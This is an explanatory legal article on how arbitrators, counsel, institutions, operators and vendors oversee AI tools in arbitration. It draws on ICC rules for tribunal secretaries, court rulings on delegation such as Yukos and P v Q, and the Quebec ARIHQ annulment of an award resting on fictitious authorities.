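# Human oversight of AI in arbitration: the duties of arbitrators, counsel, institutions, outsourced operators and vendors

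## How an arbitration works and who handles its AI tools

Arbitration is a private way to decide a legal dispute. The parties agree to have arbitrators, usually one or three, decide it instead of a court, and to accept the decision as binding. The arbitrators on a case are called the tribunal, and their decision is called the award. Companies use arbitration mainly for cross-border contracts, where neither side wants to litigate in the other's home courts. In the United States, employers and unions also use it for workplace grievances.

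Lawyers have used software to sort documents for years. Generative AI, which writes text in response to instructions, is now also used for legal research, translation, summaries and draft awards. Its mistakes often look like competent work, so someone has to check what it produces. An arbitration involves an unusually large number of people, and each of them can assume that someone else has already checked the output.

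### From agreement to award

Most arbitrations start from a clause in a contract that the parties signed before the dispute. The clause normally names a set of rules and a seat, which is the place whose law and courts supervise the arbitration, though the hearing may happen elsewhere. When a dispute arises, the claimant files a request and the respondent answers it. If there are three arbitrators, each side typically nominates one, and the two nominees or an institution choose the president. The tribunal sets a timetable, and the parties then exchange written submissions, demand documents from each other, and question witnesses and experts at a hearing. Finally, the arbitrators deliberate and write an award with reasons.

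Parties to an arbitration choose their arbitrators, whereas litigants in court cannot choose their judge. *International Dispute Resolution Survey* (Alexander, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), conducted for Singapore's Ministry of Law, surveyed 276 corporate clients and outside counsel. Of those who answered, 98% rated knowledge of the industry or issue as important or crucial when choosing an arbitrator, and 98% said the same of experience in conducting arbitrations. Because the appointment is personal, an arbitrator may not hand the decision itself to anyone else. A Southern California arbitrator quoted by Cameron (2026), in *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, said of an arbitrator's reasons for a decision, "The parties have bargained for those reasons, not for AI's."

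An arbitral institution, such as the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris, administers the case but normally does not decide it. It publishes the rules, appoints arbitrators when the parties cannot agree, and handles fees. The ICC's Court, an administrative body despite its name, also reads draft awards before the tribunal issues them. Under article 37(3) of the 2026 ICC rules, the Court considers, as far as practicable, whether the award will be valid and enforceable. Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* treats this step as the ICC's distinctive asset. The law firm CMS points out that the 2026 rules have no express provision on AI.

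### What a court can do to an award

Losing parties usually pay. In the survey by Alexander and colleagues, 63% of respondents said that parties comply voluntarily more than three-quarters of the time. If the loser refuses, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award wherever the loser has assets. The New York Convention of 1958, a treaty with 172 state parties, requires courts in those states to enforce awards unless a listed exception applies.

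The loser has two ways to fight back. One is to ask a court at the seat to set the award aside, which means cancelling it. Many countries have taken their rules on this from the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template statute drafted by the United Nations' trade law commission. Its article 34 allows a court to set an award aside only where:

- a party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid;
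- a party had no proper notice of the case or could not present its side;
- the award decides matters that the parties never submitted;
- the make-up of the tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties agreed or, where they agreed nothing, from the Model Law;
- the law of the seat does not permit arbitration of that kind of dispute;
- the award conflicts with the public policy of the seat.

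The challenger has to prove any of the first four grounds. A court can find either of the last two on its own initiative. The time limit for a challenge is normally three months from receipt of the award.

The other way is to wait and resist enforcement abroad. Article V of the New York Convention has nearly the same list, but also lets a court refuse to enforce an award that is not yet binding, or that a court at the seat has set aside or suspended.

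Neither list includes a plain mistake. If an arbitrator misreads a contract or trusts a bad summary of the evidence, the award will stand unless the fault also fits one of these grounds. There are exceptions, such as the limited appeal on a point of law that English law allows unless the parties exclude it. But errors of fact generally aren't corrected after the award is issued, so someone has to catch an AI tool's mistakes before then.

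### One e-mail on its way through a case

In an invented dispute over a factory in Brazil, the arbitration is seated in Singapore and conducted in English. The contractor wants more time and money because steel came late. Months earlier, its site engineer had written to the owner, in Portuguese, that the steel *might* arrive late. Part of the claim depends on whether that e-mail was a warning of possible delay or notice of a definite one.

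Counsel, the lawyers who represent a party, first have to find the e-mail among several hundred thousand files. They often use technology-assisted review, in which lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, and software learns from those marks and ranks the rest. A newer method uses a language model to assess each file against written instructions. An outside review company may run either method. If the tool ranks the engineer's e-mail too low, a human may never open it, and the omission is hard to notice because it leaves no visible error.

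Suppose the tool does find the message, and a translation tool then turns "might arrive late" into "will arrive late" in fluent English. Counsel next ask a research tool whether such a message counts as notice under the contract. Specialist products for this include the legal publisher Jus Mundi's research agent, whose second version launched in September 2025, and Wolters Kluwer's arbitration library, which added AI summaries and conversational search two months later. The main danger at this stage is hallucination, where a tool presents an invented authority as real. At the hearing, the engineer testifies and speech-recognition software produces the transcript. If the software dropped a "not", the error would do as much damage as the mistranslation.

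The tribunal now has a file of thousands of pages, and an arbitrator asks an AI tool to summarise the evidence on delay. White & Case and Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025) found that 66% of respondents thought it appropriate for arbitrators to have AI summarise submissions or evidence. One who disagreed objected that "summarising the facts is part of the cognitive process of decision-making". The invented e-mail supports this objection, because a summary reporting that the engineer gave notice of a delay has already settled half the point in dispute.

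The last stage is drafting the award. About 77% of respondents accepted AI help with calculating damages, costs and interest, and 60% accepted it for drafting the procedural parts of awards and orders, but only 23% accepted it for the reasoning. Most respondents therefore accepted AI help with damages, but every damages expert whom the researchers interviewed had profound reservations about calculations whose method and assumptions nobody can inspect. The question also told respondents to assume that the tribunal would oversee the process and review the output, so their answers show approval of supervised use, not whether tribunals actually supervise it.

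By this stage the word "will" is in the draft award, several steps removed from the Portuguese verb. Comparing the draft with the tribunal's summary would not reveal the mistake, because the summary contains it too. Verification means checking an output against the original source, so here someone who reads Portuguese has to read the e-mail.

### Who holds which task

Seven kinds of actor may have had a hand in that sentence.

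| Actor | Part in the arbitration | Contact with the AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Brings or defends the claim | Hands over its files; may restrict which tools its lawyers use |
| Counsel | Represent a party | Choose review, translation and research tools; file the results |
| Arbitrator | Decides the case, alone or with others | May use tools to search, summarise or draft |
| Institution | Administers the case | Sets rules; sometimes supplies a tool |
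| Outsourced operator | Runs a tool for one of the above | Handles review or translation day to day |
| Vendor | Builds, sells or maintains the product | Configures and updates it |
| Model developer | Trains the underlying language model | Supplies the model inside the vendor's product, usually with no link to the case |

These roles can overlap. A vendor may train its own model, and an institution may build its own tool.

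The work on a tool also divides into four tasks. Design is building and configuring the tool. Deployment is choosing it and putting it to use in a particular case. Monitoring is checking how it performs during use and after changes, such as a software update. Verification is checking a single output. In the Brazilian case, the vendor designed the translation tool on top of another company's model, and counsel deployed it on the engineer's mailbox. The review company monitored it by having bilingual staff check a few hundred translations each week. A junior lawyer was responsible for verifying the translation of the one e-mail that counsel meant to quote.

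Doing one of these jobs well does not get the others done. Even if the weekly samples show that 98% of translations are accurate, the engineer's e-mail could be among the other 2%. The junior lawyer who corrects its translation learns almost nothing about the accuracy of the other translations in the mailbox. The EU's AI Act makes a related distinction between the "provider" who supplies a system and the "deployer" who uses it.

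In September 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025), the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, announced an AI arbitrator for construction cases decided on documents alone. It had trained the tool on arbitrators' reasoning in its own past cases. According to Alexander and colleagues, both parties must opt in, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award and revises it if needed. So the institution designs the tool, the parties agree to its use, and one person checks the draft award.

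That arrangement is an example of a human in the loop: a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. Human oversight is broader and more demanding. It means supervision by people who can understand a tool's output, reject it and stop its use. Either can exist without the other. An arbitrator who approves a translated exhibit but cannot read the original language is in the loop but oversees very little. A law firm partner who can withdraw a failing tool exercises oversight even without seeing each output. The law firm Troutman (2026) expects the future of AI in arbitration to depend on how firmly human judgment stays "in the loop" at each stage. For the engineer's e-mail, it is more useful to ask whether the human at each stage could have spotted the wrong verb.

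Cain, Spence and colleagues cite an English tax tribunal judge who disclosed having used AI to summarise the documents, but not for legal research. The judge treated the summaries as a first draft, verified them personally and was satisfied that they were accurate. Whoever chose and maintained the tool was responsible for whether it suited tax files in general and whether it kept working after its next update.

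### How many arbitrators and lawyers use AI

The largest survey is by Queen Mary University of London and White & Case. White & Case, a law firm with a big arbitration practice, supported the research. Between October and December 2024, 2,402 people completed the questionnaire. Of these, 35% were lawyers in private practice, 17% were arbitrators, and 14% divided their time about equally between the two roles. Anyone interested could take part, so the sample is broad but self-selected. Over the previous five years, 64% had used AI for factual or legal research, though most of those only "sometimes". But 72% had never used it to draft submissions, and 71% had never used it to evaluate legal arguments. Within five years, 66% expected to use it for submissions.

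Arbitrators surveyed separately look more cautious. Katz and Gough (2025), in *Generative AI and the National Academy of Arbitrators*, surveyed members of an American body of workplace arbitrators in late 2024, with funding from the Academy's research foundation. Of about 600 members asked, 219 replied, and 13% of those had used generative AI in their work as neutrals, though a differently worded question gave 17%. Among the users, 46% had searched documents with it and 33% had summarised briefs or case law. Only 4%, or about one person, had used it to draft an actual decision.

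These are not typical international arbitrators. Cameron, who belonged to the Academy's AI study group, puts the members' average age well above 70. Cameron also compares their 13% with the 31% of lawyers who reported using generative AI in a 2025 American Bar Association survey. The Association's 2024 figure of 27% is a fairer comparison, and is still double the arbitrators' figure. The Academy also found that 96% of the arbitrators had never knowingly seen an advocate use generative AI in a case, which bears more directly on oversight. Given the figures for lawyers, some advocates had surely used it. An arbitrator who does not know that an AI tool produced a document has no particular reason to check it for the tool's mistakes.

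Later figures point to heavier use, at least among lawyers and clients. Of the people Alexander and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 76% rated generative AI useful or extremely useful in arbitration. Among those who had used it, 89% had used drafting and document-generation tools, and 35% had used specialist legal research tools. These two percentages cover only users, so they cannot be compared directly with the 72% who, a year earlier, had never drafted submissions with AI. They do suggest that general drafting tools have spread faster than products built for lawyers.

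The newest study, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. The American Arbitration Association conducted the study with Jus Mundi, and both organisations supply AI tools. Experience may produce the trust, as the title suggests, but it could equally be that people who trusted the tools from the start kept using them.

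## Tribunal secretaries: the existing rules on delegated work

Arbitrators relied on junior lawyers to organise their files and draft their documents long before AI was available. On larger cases, the junior lawyer often has the formal title of tribunal secretary and tends to come from the presiding arbitrator's law firm. Some practitioners worry that a secretary who does much of the work becomes a "fourth arbitrator" whom nobody appointed. Institutions and courts have therefore had to decide how much work an arbitrator may delegate, and some lawyers now want to apply the same limits to AI.

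### The ICC's rule

Until 2026 the ICC dealt with secretaries only in its Note to Parties, a guidance document that had covered them since 2012 (Daino, Fontanelli and De Rosa, *The new 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules*, 2026). The ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect on 1 June 2026, give them their own article. Under article 44, the tribunal may appoint a secretary after consulting the parties. The secretary works under the tribunal's direction and control, must be as independent, impartial and discreet as an arbitrator, and must sign a statement of impartiality and independence before starting. The tribunal may not delegate its decision-making authority.

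The Note still supplies the detail. In its June 2026 version, the ICC (2026) requires "strict and continuous supervision" and makes the tribunal responsible for whatever the secretary does. Paragraph 211 gives examples of permitted work:

- organising hearings, keeping the file and writing to the parties for the tribunal;
- attending hearings and deliberations and taking notes;
- legal research;
- drafting procedural orders and the factual portions of an award, such as the chronology and the summary of each side's position;
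- proofreading, and checking citations, dates and cross-references.

Drafting the tribunal's reasons is not among the examples. If it is unclear whether a secretary may do a task, the tribunal or the secretary should ask the ICC's Secretariat.

Paragraph 210 repeats the ban on delegating decisions and adds that a secretary's memoranda do not release the tribunal from its duty to "personally review the file and/or draft itself" any decision. If "and/or" is read as "and", arbitrators must write their own decisions, but if it is read as "or", an arbitrator who has studied the file might be allowed to sign a text that someone else drafted. A September 2026 post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog paraphrases the duty with "and", which is stricter than the text. On either reading, the tribunal cannot rely on a secretary's memo instead of the file. The tribunal must also review any factual portions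 that the secretary drafts, though the Note does not prescribe a method.

Delegating the chronology to a secretary is riskier than it looks. In the hypothetical Brazilian dispute, a secretary who worked from the translated e-mail would repeat the mistranslated verb in the chronology, and the error would end up in the award.

### How courts have drawn the line

In 1999 Peter Reynolds, a South African attorney with about forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business. Both sides agreed that he would have an assistant, and later agreed on a rate of R300 an hour, but they never agreed on the assistant's duties. After losing their claims, the sellers received itemised fee schedules and concluded that the assistant had written the award. The assistant was Dario Milo, who was then finishing legal training and now co-heads a law firm's AI disputes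 unit. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) confirms having written the first draft.

The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa, in *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), let the award stand. The court considered whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Reynolds had sworn that he and Milo discussed the merits throughout and that Milo knew the intended result before drafting anything. Reynolds then spent 15 hours rewriting the draft and discussing it with Milo. Nobody produced evidence to the contrary.

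Consent also helped Reynolds. The sellers said they had expected Milo to be little more than a court clerk, but the court said that the hourly rate and a letter describing the case as complex had indicated a larger role. The sellers had accepted that Milo would do research, which the court said could reasonably lead to discussion of the merits and then to a draft. In the court's view, an arbitrator breached no duty by using help that the parties had agreed to, expressly or by implication.

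The award also recorded as undisputed that neither side relied on one of the contract's conditions for payment, although the sellers had argued that the buyer had failed to disprove it. The court called this a "cardinal" error. Without it, Reynolds would presumably have rejected the set-off that cost the sellers about R1.8 million in interest. The sellers still bore the loss, because an honest mistake is not misconduct. The court did not ask who first wrote the sentence. Fifteen hours of work on the draft had been enough to make the award Reynolds's own, but had not removed the error.

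In March 2016 the chairman of a London tribunal meant to forward an e-mail from one party's lawyers to the tribunal's secretary, asking "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?" He sent it by mistake to a paralegal at that party's law firm. The party challenged all three arbitrators, claiming that they had left three procedural decisions to the secretary. A panel of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) rejected that complaint but removed the chairman over remarks made at a conference. The party then asked an English judge to remove the other two arbitrators.

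The party alleging improper delegation relied mainly on time sheets. On the decision that took the longest, about producing documents, the secretary had spent 33 hours, the chairman 45, and the co-arbitrators 10 and 13.5. On a request to pause the arbitration, the secretary had spent 14 hours and the chairman 10. The High Court of England and Wales was not persuaded in *P v Q & Ors* (2017). Mr Justice Popplewell held that each arbitrator must bring "personal and independent judgment" to the decision, consider both sides' submissions and use reasonable diligence. An arbitrator can do this after hearing a secretary's opinion. The parties had also agreed to the secretary's appointment without limiting the secretary's tasks.

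Popplewell saw a danger that secretaries would influence decisions and recommended never asking them for a view on the merits, but an arbitrator who departs from that best practice does not automatically breach a legal duty. Under the judgment, co-arbitrators also have no duty to monitor how an experienced chairman uses a secretary unless something alerts them to a problem. If courts apply the same rule to AI, two arbitrators could approve a draft without knowing that the chairman had generated it with a chatbot, and they would have done nothing wrong as long as they had judged the draft for themselves.

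Far more money was at stake in the Yukos case, in which a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia in 2014 to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the Yukos oil company. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, partly because the tribunal's assistant, Mr Valasek, had allegedly written much of them. Puertas and Álvarez describe the evidence in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*. Valasek billed 2,625 hours in the second phase of the case, against an average of 1,661 for each arbitrator, although two other people were handling the administration. Russia also hired two linguists to compare the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and the arbitrators. One attributed at least 60–70% of the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and damages to Valasek, and the other attributed at least 41%.

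In February 2020 the Hague Court of Appeal rejected the complaint, even though it was prepared to assume that Valasek had written large parts of those chapters. Linguists could identify the likely author of a passage, but not whether he was following the arbitrators' instructions. Russia needed to show that the arbitrators had handed over a substantive decision or accepted drafts unchecked. It had little chance of proving either, because the tribunal and the body administering the case had refused to itemise Valasek's work, citing the secrecy of deliberations, and the court drew no inference from the refusal.

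Party consent played a smaller part here than in South Africa. The parties had made no explicit agreement about Valasek's tasks, and the tribunal had introduced him as an assistant and contact person without fully explaining the role. The appeal court considered the incomplete explanation too minor a failing to justify annulling the awards. It held that, without an agreement, the tribunal could decide how far to use an assistant for drafting.

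The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) dismissed Russia's further appeal on this point with abbreviated reasons, but partly annulled the appeal judgment on another. An Amsterdam court rejected the rest of Russia's challenge in 2024 (RFE/RL, *Dutch Court Rejects Russia's Appeal Against Order To Pay Over $50 Billion*). The shareholders and Russia were still litigating in the High Court of England and Wales in 2026 (*Hulley Enterprises Ltd v. The Russian Federation*).

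None of these challengers could see the tribunal's deliberations, so they relied on fee schedules, time sheets and one stray e-mail. The parties receive no itemised bill for an arbitrator's use of a chatbot. Invented citations may reveal that use, as in the Quebec case of *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, but a polished draft with real citations could pass unnoticed.

### Applying the secretary test to AI

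The Wolters Kluwer post defends the 2026 ICC rules' silence on AI, on the ground that a rulebook revised every five years suits a technology that changes every five months badly. It also argues that the rules on secretaries already contain the right test. The argument has five steps:

1. The ICC's Note sorts work by kind. Paragraph 210 keeps decisions with the tribunal, and paragraph 211 describes the help it may accept.
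2. The line exists to stop another's output from replacing the reasoning of the arbitrator to whom the parties gave the mandate.
3. An AI tool's output can replace that reasoning just as a junior lawyer's can.
4. On matters that the rules do not expressly cover, article 46 tells the tribunal to act in their spirit and make every effort to ensure that the award is enforceable. AI is one of those matters.
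5. So AI may help where a secretary may help, with safeguards, and may not decide.

Steps 2 and 3 are hard to fault. A South African judge has reasoned this way about courts. Milo describes a July 2026 family case, *FJL v TGO*, in which Justice Ingrid Opperman found 11 discrepancies in an acting judge's ruling, including a reference to a case that did not exist. Opperman did not find that the acting judge had used AI, but wrote that a judgment whose "true decision-maker was a machine" would violate the constitutional right to a fair hearing.

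Practitioners also seem to accept help from secretaries and AI partly according to the task. In a 2012 survey cited in *P v Q*, 60.2% accepted secretaries drafting procedural orders and 45.2% accepted them drafting parts of the award. The gap was wider for AI in the Queen Mary and White & Case survey, where far more respondents accepted its help with procedural text than with the reasoning. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the comparison is only rough.

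Step 4 is weaker. The post rejects the possible objection that article 46 is boilerplate, on the ground that it is the operative rule for everything the rules leave out. But article 46 is about enforceability, and a plain mistake rarely makes an award unenforceable. The article may oblige an arbitrator to check that the cited cases exist, but it would do little about a "might" changed to "will", which the duty of personal review covers better.

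Step 1 of the post overstates its case in claiming that the secretary provisions are not concerned with who performs a task. Much of article 44 is about the secretary's independence, impartiality, confidentiality and signed statement. The ban on delegating the decision does carry over easily to software, because an arbitrator cannot delegate the decision even to a vetted lawyer. But paragraph 211 permits work by people who have met article 44's conditions, and it doesn't follow that a tool that cannot meet them may do the same work.

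The post then sorts AI uses into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Search, translation, transcription, formatting, checking a citation against a real database | No disclosure needed |
| Generative-assistive | Summaries of the record, chronologies, factual narrative, legal memoranda | Disclosure to the parties, verification of every output against the source, personal review by the tribunal |
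| Decisional | Weighing evidence, evaluating arguments, generating the award's reasoning or conclusions | Forbidden, even with the parties' consent |

The first two tiers differ in whether the system composes statements that could end up in the award. The post concedes that one research query can produce both kinds of output, and attaches the duties to the output that could end up in the award. By that criterion, translation and transcription are in the wrong tier, since both produce wording that can reach the award, as the Brazilian mistranslation did. They belong in the second tier whenever the tribunal relies on the translated or transcribed passage.

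The third tier is stricter than the case law. The Hague court was willing to assume that Valasek had drafted large parts of the chapters on liability and damages, and it upheld the awards because the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the drafts. An arbitrator who reached a decision first, instructed an AI tool to write it up and then reworked the text could raise the same defence. It might succeed, but it is untested for AI drafting, so relying on it would be risky.

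### What a secretary has that a tool lacks

Before a secretary starts work on an ICC case, the parties receive the secretary's CV and a signed statement, so they can look for connections to the other side and object. But they usually do not know which company supplies an arbitrator's AI tool, let alone whose model it uses. If the contractor in the Brazilian case had invested in the supplier, the owner would want to know, but article 44 would not require anyone to disclose the investment.

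A secretary also has a personal duty of confidentiality, which an AI tool cannot have. The tool's vendor may have promised the arbitrator secrecy in a contract, but the parties have not signed it and may be unable to enforce it. They can still rely on the arbitrator's own duty. As Daino and colleagues explain, the 2026 rules now expressly require arbitrators to keep the case confidential, so an arbitrator who pastes an exhibit into a consumer chatbot may be in breach whatever the vendor does with it.

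The ability to question an assistant also matters. Reynolds could ask Milo about the basis for a paragraph, and Milo could point to the testimony behind it. A chatbot will answer the same question, but the tribunal would have to verify that answer too. The tribunal can dismiss a careless secretary and review the work. It can stop using an AI tool just as quickly, but that does not retrieve files already on the vendor's servers.

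An AI tool may leave a better record of its exchanges with the arbitrator than a human assistant would. Reynolds and Milo talked through the case in person, and the court had to rely on Reynolds's sworn account. Many AI products keep a log of instructions and outputs, which could show whether the arbitrator reached a view before asking for a draft. However, a court might never see the log if the tribunal invoked the secrecy of deliberations, as the Yukos tribunal did.

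The tribunal remains responsible for the work whether a secretary or software does it, but a party's ability to claim compensation may differ. The ICC's rules shield arbitrators and anyone the tribunal appoints, including a secretary, from liability as far as the applicable law allows. They probably don't protect a software vendor, since the tribunal has only bought its product. A party that wanted to sue the vendor would still need a legal basis for its claim, and it normally has no contract with the vendor.

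### Whether the parties can agree to more

The Wolters Kluwer post maintains that AI cannot decide a case even if both parties consent, because the decision is part of the mandate they gave the arbitrator. Milo, however, argues that because arbitration rests on consent, parties can always give AI a more substantive role, provided there is transparency and informed consent.

The post's reason sounds circular, because if the parties created the mandate, they ought to be able to change it. The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa described them as free to modify or withdraw the arbitrator's powers by agreement. But in one paragraph of that judgment, the court said both that an arbitrator alone must perform the duties of the office "unless the parties agree otherwise" and that "in no circumstances" may an assistant usurp the decision. The two statements are consistent if the parties can allow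 an arbitrator more help, but whoever they appoint as arbitrator must still make the decision. The court did not need to settle the point because it found that Reynolds had decided the case himself.

Milo's example, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, is also more cautious than the principle, because a human arbitrator reviews and finalises the draft award. If that review is real, much of the arrangement could be compatible with the post's argument, though not the machine's drafting of the reasons. The conflict is sharper over an agreement that removes human judgment altogether, which none of the three court cases involved.

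Such an agreement would block some challenges, because the losing party could hardly complain that the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. A court could still find, on its own initiative, that the award conflicts with public policy. Awards without reasons carry a similar risk. Parties can agree to one under the ICC's new highly expedited procedure, but Daino and colleagues warn that courts in some countries may still set it aside or refuse to enforce it.

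Most arbitrators who use AI will want help with a chronology or a summary, and the practical problem with such uses is that the parties may not know about them. In South Africa, the assistant's hourly rate gave the parties notice that the work would be substantial, but a software subscription gives no such notice. Under the ICC's rules, a party that carries on without objecting to a breach loses the objection, but it can hardly object to a tool it doesn't know is being used. The Wolters Kluwer post proposes dealing with AI in the first procedural order. The tribunal could use that order to name the tool and its tasks, and ask the parties for objections before using it.

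## ARIHQ and LaPaglia: court challenges to an arbitrator's use of AI

If a party learns of an arbitrator's AI use only after the award, it can no longer object during the case and has to go to court. On 22 April 2026 a judge in Montreal set aside an award because the authorities supporting it did not exist. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an AI-drafted award before. Four months earlier, a federal judge in California had dismissed a similar complaint without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI.

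### A claim for unpaid beds

The Montreal case is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). It began with Centre de Santé Osman, a private business that houses and cares for adults on behalf of the public health service. In August 2019 Osman signed two contracts with a Montreal health authority, which has since become part of the agency Santé Québec. The first resident arrived only in July 2022. Osman claimed about C$1,225,000 for the time in between, when it said beds had been available.

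The contracts incorporated a national agreement that ARIHQ, an association of such homes, had negotiated with the health ministry. Under that agreement, a home had 90 days from an event, or from learning of it, to send a written notice of disagreement. Osman first asked for back pay in August 2021, and the health authority refused for the last time on 3 November 2021. ARIHQ did not send the notice until 1 August 2024.

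The two sides chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten names attached to the agreement. On 7 July 2025 he heard half a day of argument about the deadline, and on 8 August he dismissed the claim as too late. He did not decide whether Osman was owed the money.

ARIHQ and Osman applied on 5 and 6 November, just inside the three-month limit, to have the award set aside. They argued that the 90-day deadline was contrary to public order, the Quebec term for public policy. They also argued that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, because the award relied on non-existent authorities and he had apparently left part of the decision to an AI tool.

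### Why the public-order argument failed

Article 2884 of Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties to agree on a limitation period other than the legal one, which is three years for a breach of contract. Parties therefore cannot shorten it to 90 days.

Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument for two reasons. First, an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment in Quebec, even if the error concerns a rule of public order. The court intervenes only if the result is irreconcilable with fundamental principles. Second, the clause required notice before any claim, which is different from limiting the time for suing. In 2012 the Quebec Court of Appeal had upheld a clause that gave a building contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim, and had rejected the same objection under article 2884.

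So there was a genuine precedent for the arbitrator's result, but he had reached it by treating the clause as a contractual forfeiture of the right to claim. The judge noted that in Quebec a forfeiture has to come from legislation. This made no difference to the public-order ground, because faulty reasoning that leads to an acceptable result is still only an error of law.

### From five false references to a finding of delegation

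Article 646 of the Code of Civil Procedure also allows a court to annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure. Santé Québec pointed out that using AI is not on the article's list of grounds. The judge agreed, but thought that the way this arbitrator had used it could still breach the procedure. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Parties to an arbitration choose the person who will decide their dispute, so they are entitled to a decision by that person.
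2. The agreed procedure covers the deliberations as well as the hearing. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, partly so that the award reflects their opinion and nobody else's.
3. Writing reasons is part of deciding. The judge quoted an earlier remark by the Court of Appeal that people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.
4. An arbitrator may therefore use research assistants, translators or citation tools, but must remain responsible for the drafting.
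5. Every authority that this arbitrator had added in support of his own conclusion was fictitious. The other cases in the award appeared only where he summarised the parties' arguments.
6. It was therefore more likely than not that he had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

Step 5 relied on five references. One was a 2016 article that nobody could find. Three were court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The last was an arbitral award that, according to the Quebec legal publisher SOQUIJ, did not exist. A decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day deadline in the Labour Code, whereas the arbitrator had cited the award for a 30-day deadline in a contract.

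Santé Québec objected that without an expert the court could not find that the arbitrator had used AI or that the authorities were fictitious. The judge replied that the standard in a civil case is the balance of probabilities, and that the reference numbers demonstrably led elsewhere. That reply supports the finding that the authorities were fictitious better than the finding that the arbitrator used AI, which the judge inferred from the kind of mistake. The judgment identifies no AI tool and no witness who saw the arbitrator use one. The arbitrator was named in the proceedings, but the judgment lists no lawyer for him and records no explanation from him.

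An explanation from the arbitrator might have mattered. Santé Québec cited two Federal Court decisions that had rejected complaints about immigration officers' use of a program called Chinook. The Quebec judge distinguished them because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. (Chinook is also an Excel-based display tool with no AI, according to Canada's immigration department.) In South Africa, Peter Reynolds's sworn account of how he had worked with his assistant saved his award. The Quebec judge had no such account to weigh against the five references.

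### How serious the breach had to be

Quebec courts do not annul an award over a trivial irregularity that could not have affected the result. The judge had to weigh the nature of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the proceedings and the effect on the award. In paragraph 120, he found that the breach was significant and likely to affect the parties' confidence in the result and in arbitration generally. He also found that, because the invented decisions were central to the reasoning, a party could reasonably believe that a more thorough check would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. He concluded from this that the breach had probably had a significant effect on the outcome.

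That conclusion is debatable. The judge had cited a genuine precedent for enforcing a notice deadline, and an arbitrator who researched the point properly might have found it and dismissed the claim anyway. But dismissal was not inevitable, because another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue in another dispute. The applicants won because the judge asked what a party could reasonably believe. Article 646 closely resembles provisions of the UNCITRAL Model Law and the New York Convention, but Wolters Kluwer reports that some courts applying the Convention require proof that the outcome would have been different. ARIHQ would have had much more trouble proving that.

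The judge also limited the ruling, writing that not every award with erroneous references or AI-assisted drafting should be annulled. An award might stand, for example, if the use of AI was minimal or the issue was less important. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) draws the line between AI that assists the decision-maker and AI that drives the decision. The judge left open what would happen on an ordinary appeal, where a court might uphold a correct decision despite the breach. Neither Wolters Kluwer nor Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* mentions an appeal against the judge's own ruling.

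The breach was a departure from what the parties had agreed, so there could be no breach if they had agreed to an AI decision. Arbitration Matters infers that parties who ask for such a decision would have very little room to challenge it later. It also connects the ruling with paragraph 8.2 of the Ciarb Guideline, under which arbitrators should not relinquish their decision-making powers to AI.

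One passage in the judgment could support a challenge to an award even if the award contains no false citations. The judge wrote that an AI tool absorbs whatever a user enters and may disclose it to other users, so an arbitrator who enters case material may breach the secrecy of deliberations. That is too broad a description of AI tools, because a vendor can undertake not to keep or reuse a customer's data. But the Quebec Court of Appeal has held that arbitrators must not communicate with third parties about a case they are deliberating on. A party could argue that the company running a chatbot is a third party, a question the judge did not have to decide here.

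### Delegation or carelessness

The five references are close to conclusive proof that the arbitrator did not look them up. They are weaker proof that he let software decide the case, because several histories would produce the same award:

- he gave the file to an AI tool, asked it for an award and signed the result;
- he made up his mind after the hearing, wrote his own argument and asked a tool to find authorities for it;
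- an assistant did the research with AI, and he trusted the assistant.

Only the first clearly involves delegating the decision. The third has happened in a court. In 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained errors, and later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research. False authorities can also come from a party's lawyer, but the Quebec judge had reason to rule that out because the parties' authorities appeared separately in the award.

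The judge's third step partly closes this gap. If writing reasons is how arbitrators test their decisions, an arbitrator who accepts invented support has skipped the test, even if he reached the conclusion himself. That fits the finding that the arbitrator abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome. This finding is much better supported by the evidence than the finding that he delegated his authority, and it alone might have been enough to annul the award.

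But relying on it alone would let a losing party present every badly researched award as a breach of procedure, even though courts are not supposed to review the quality of an arbitrator's legal research. Reynolds's award survived an honest mistake, and an arbitrator who cites a case from memory and gets the year wrong deserves the same protection.

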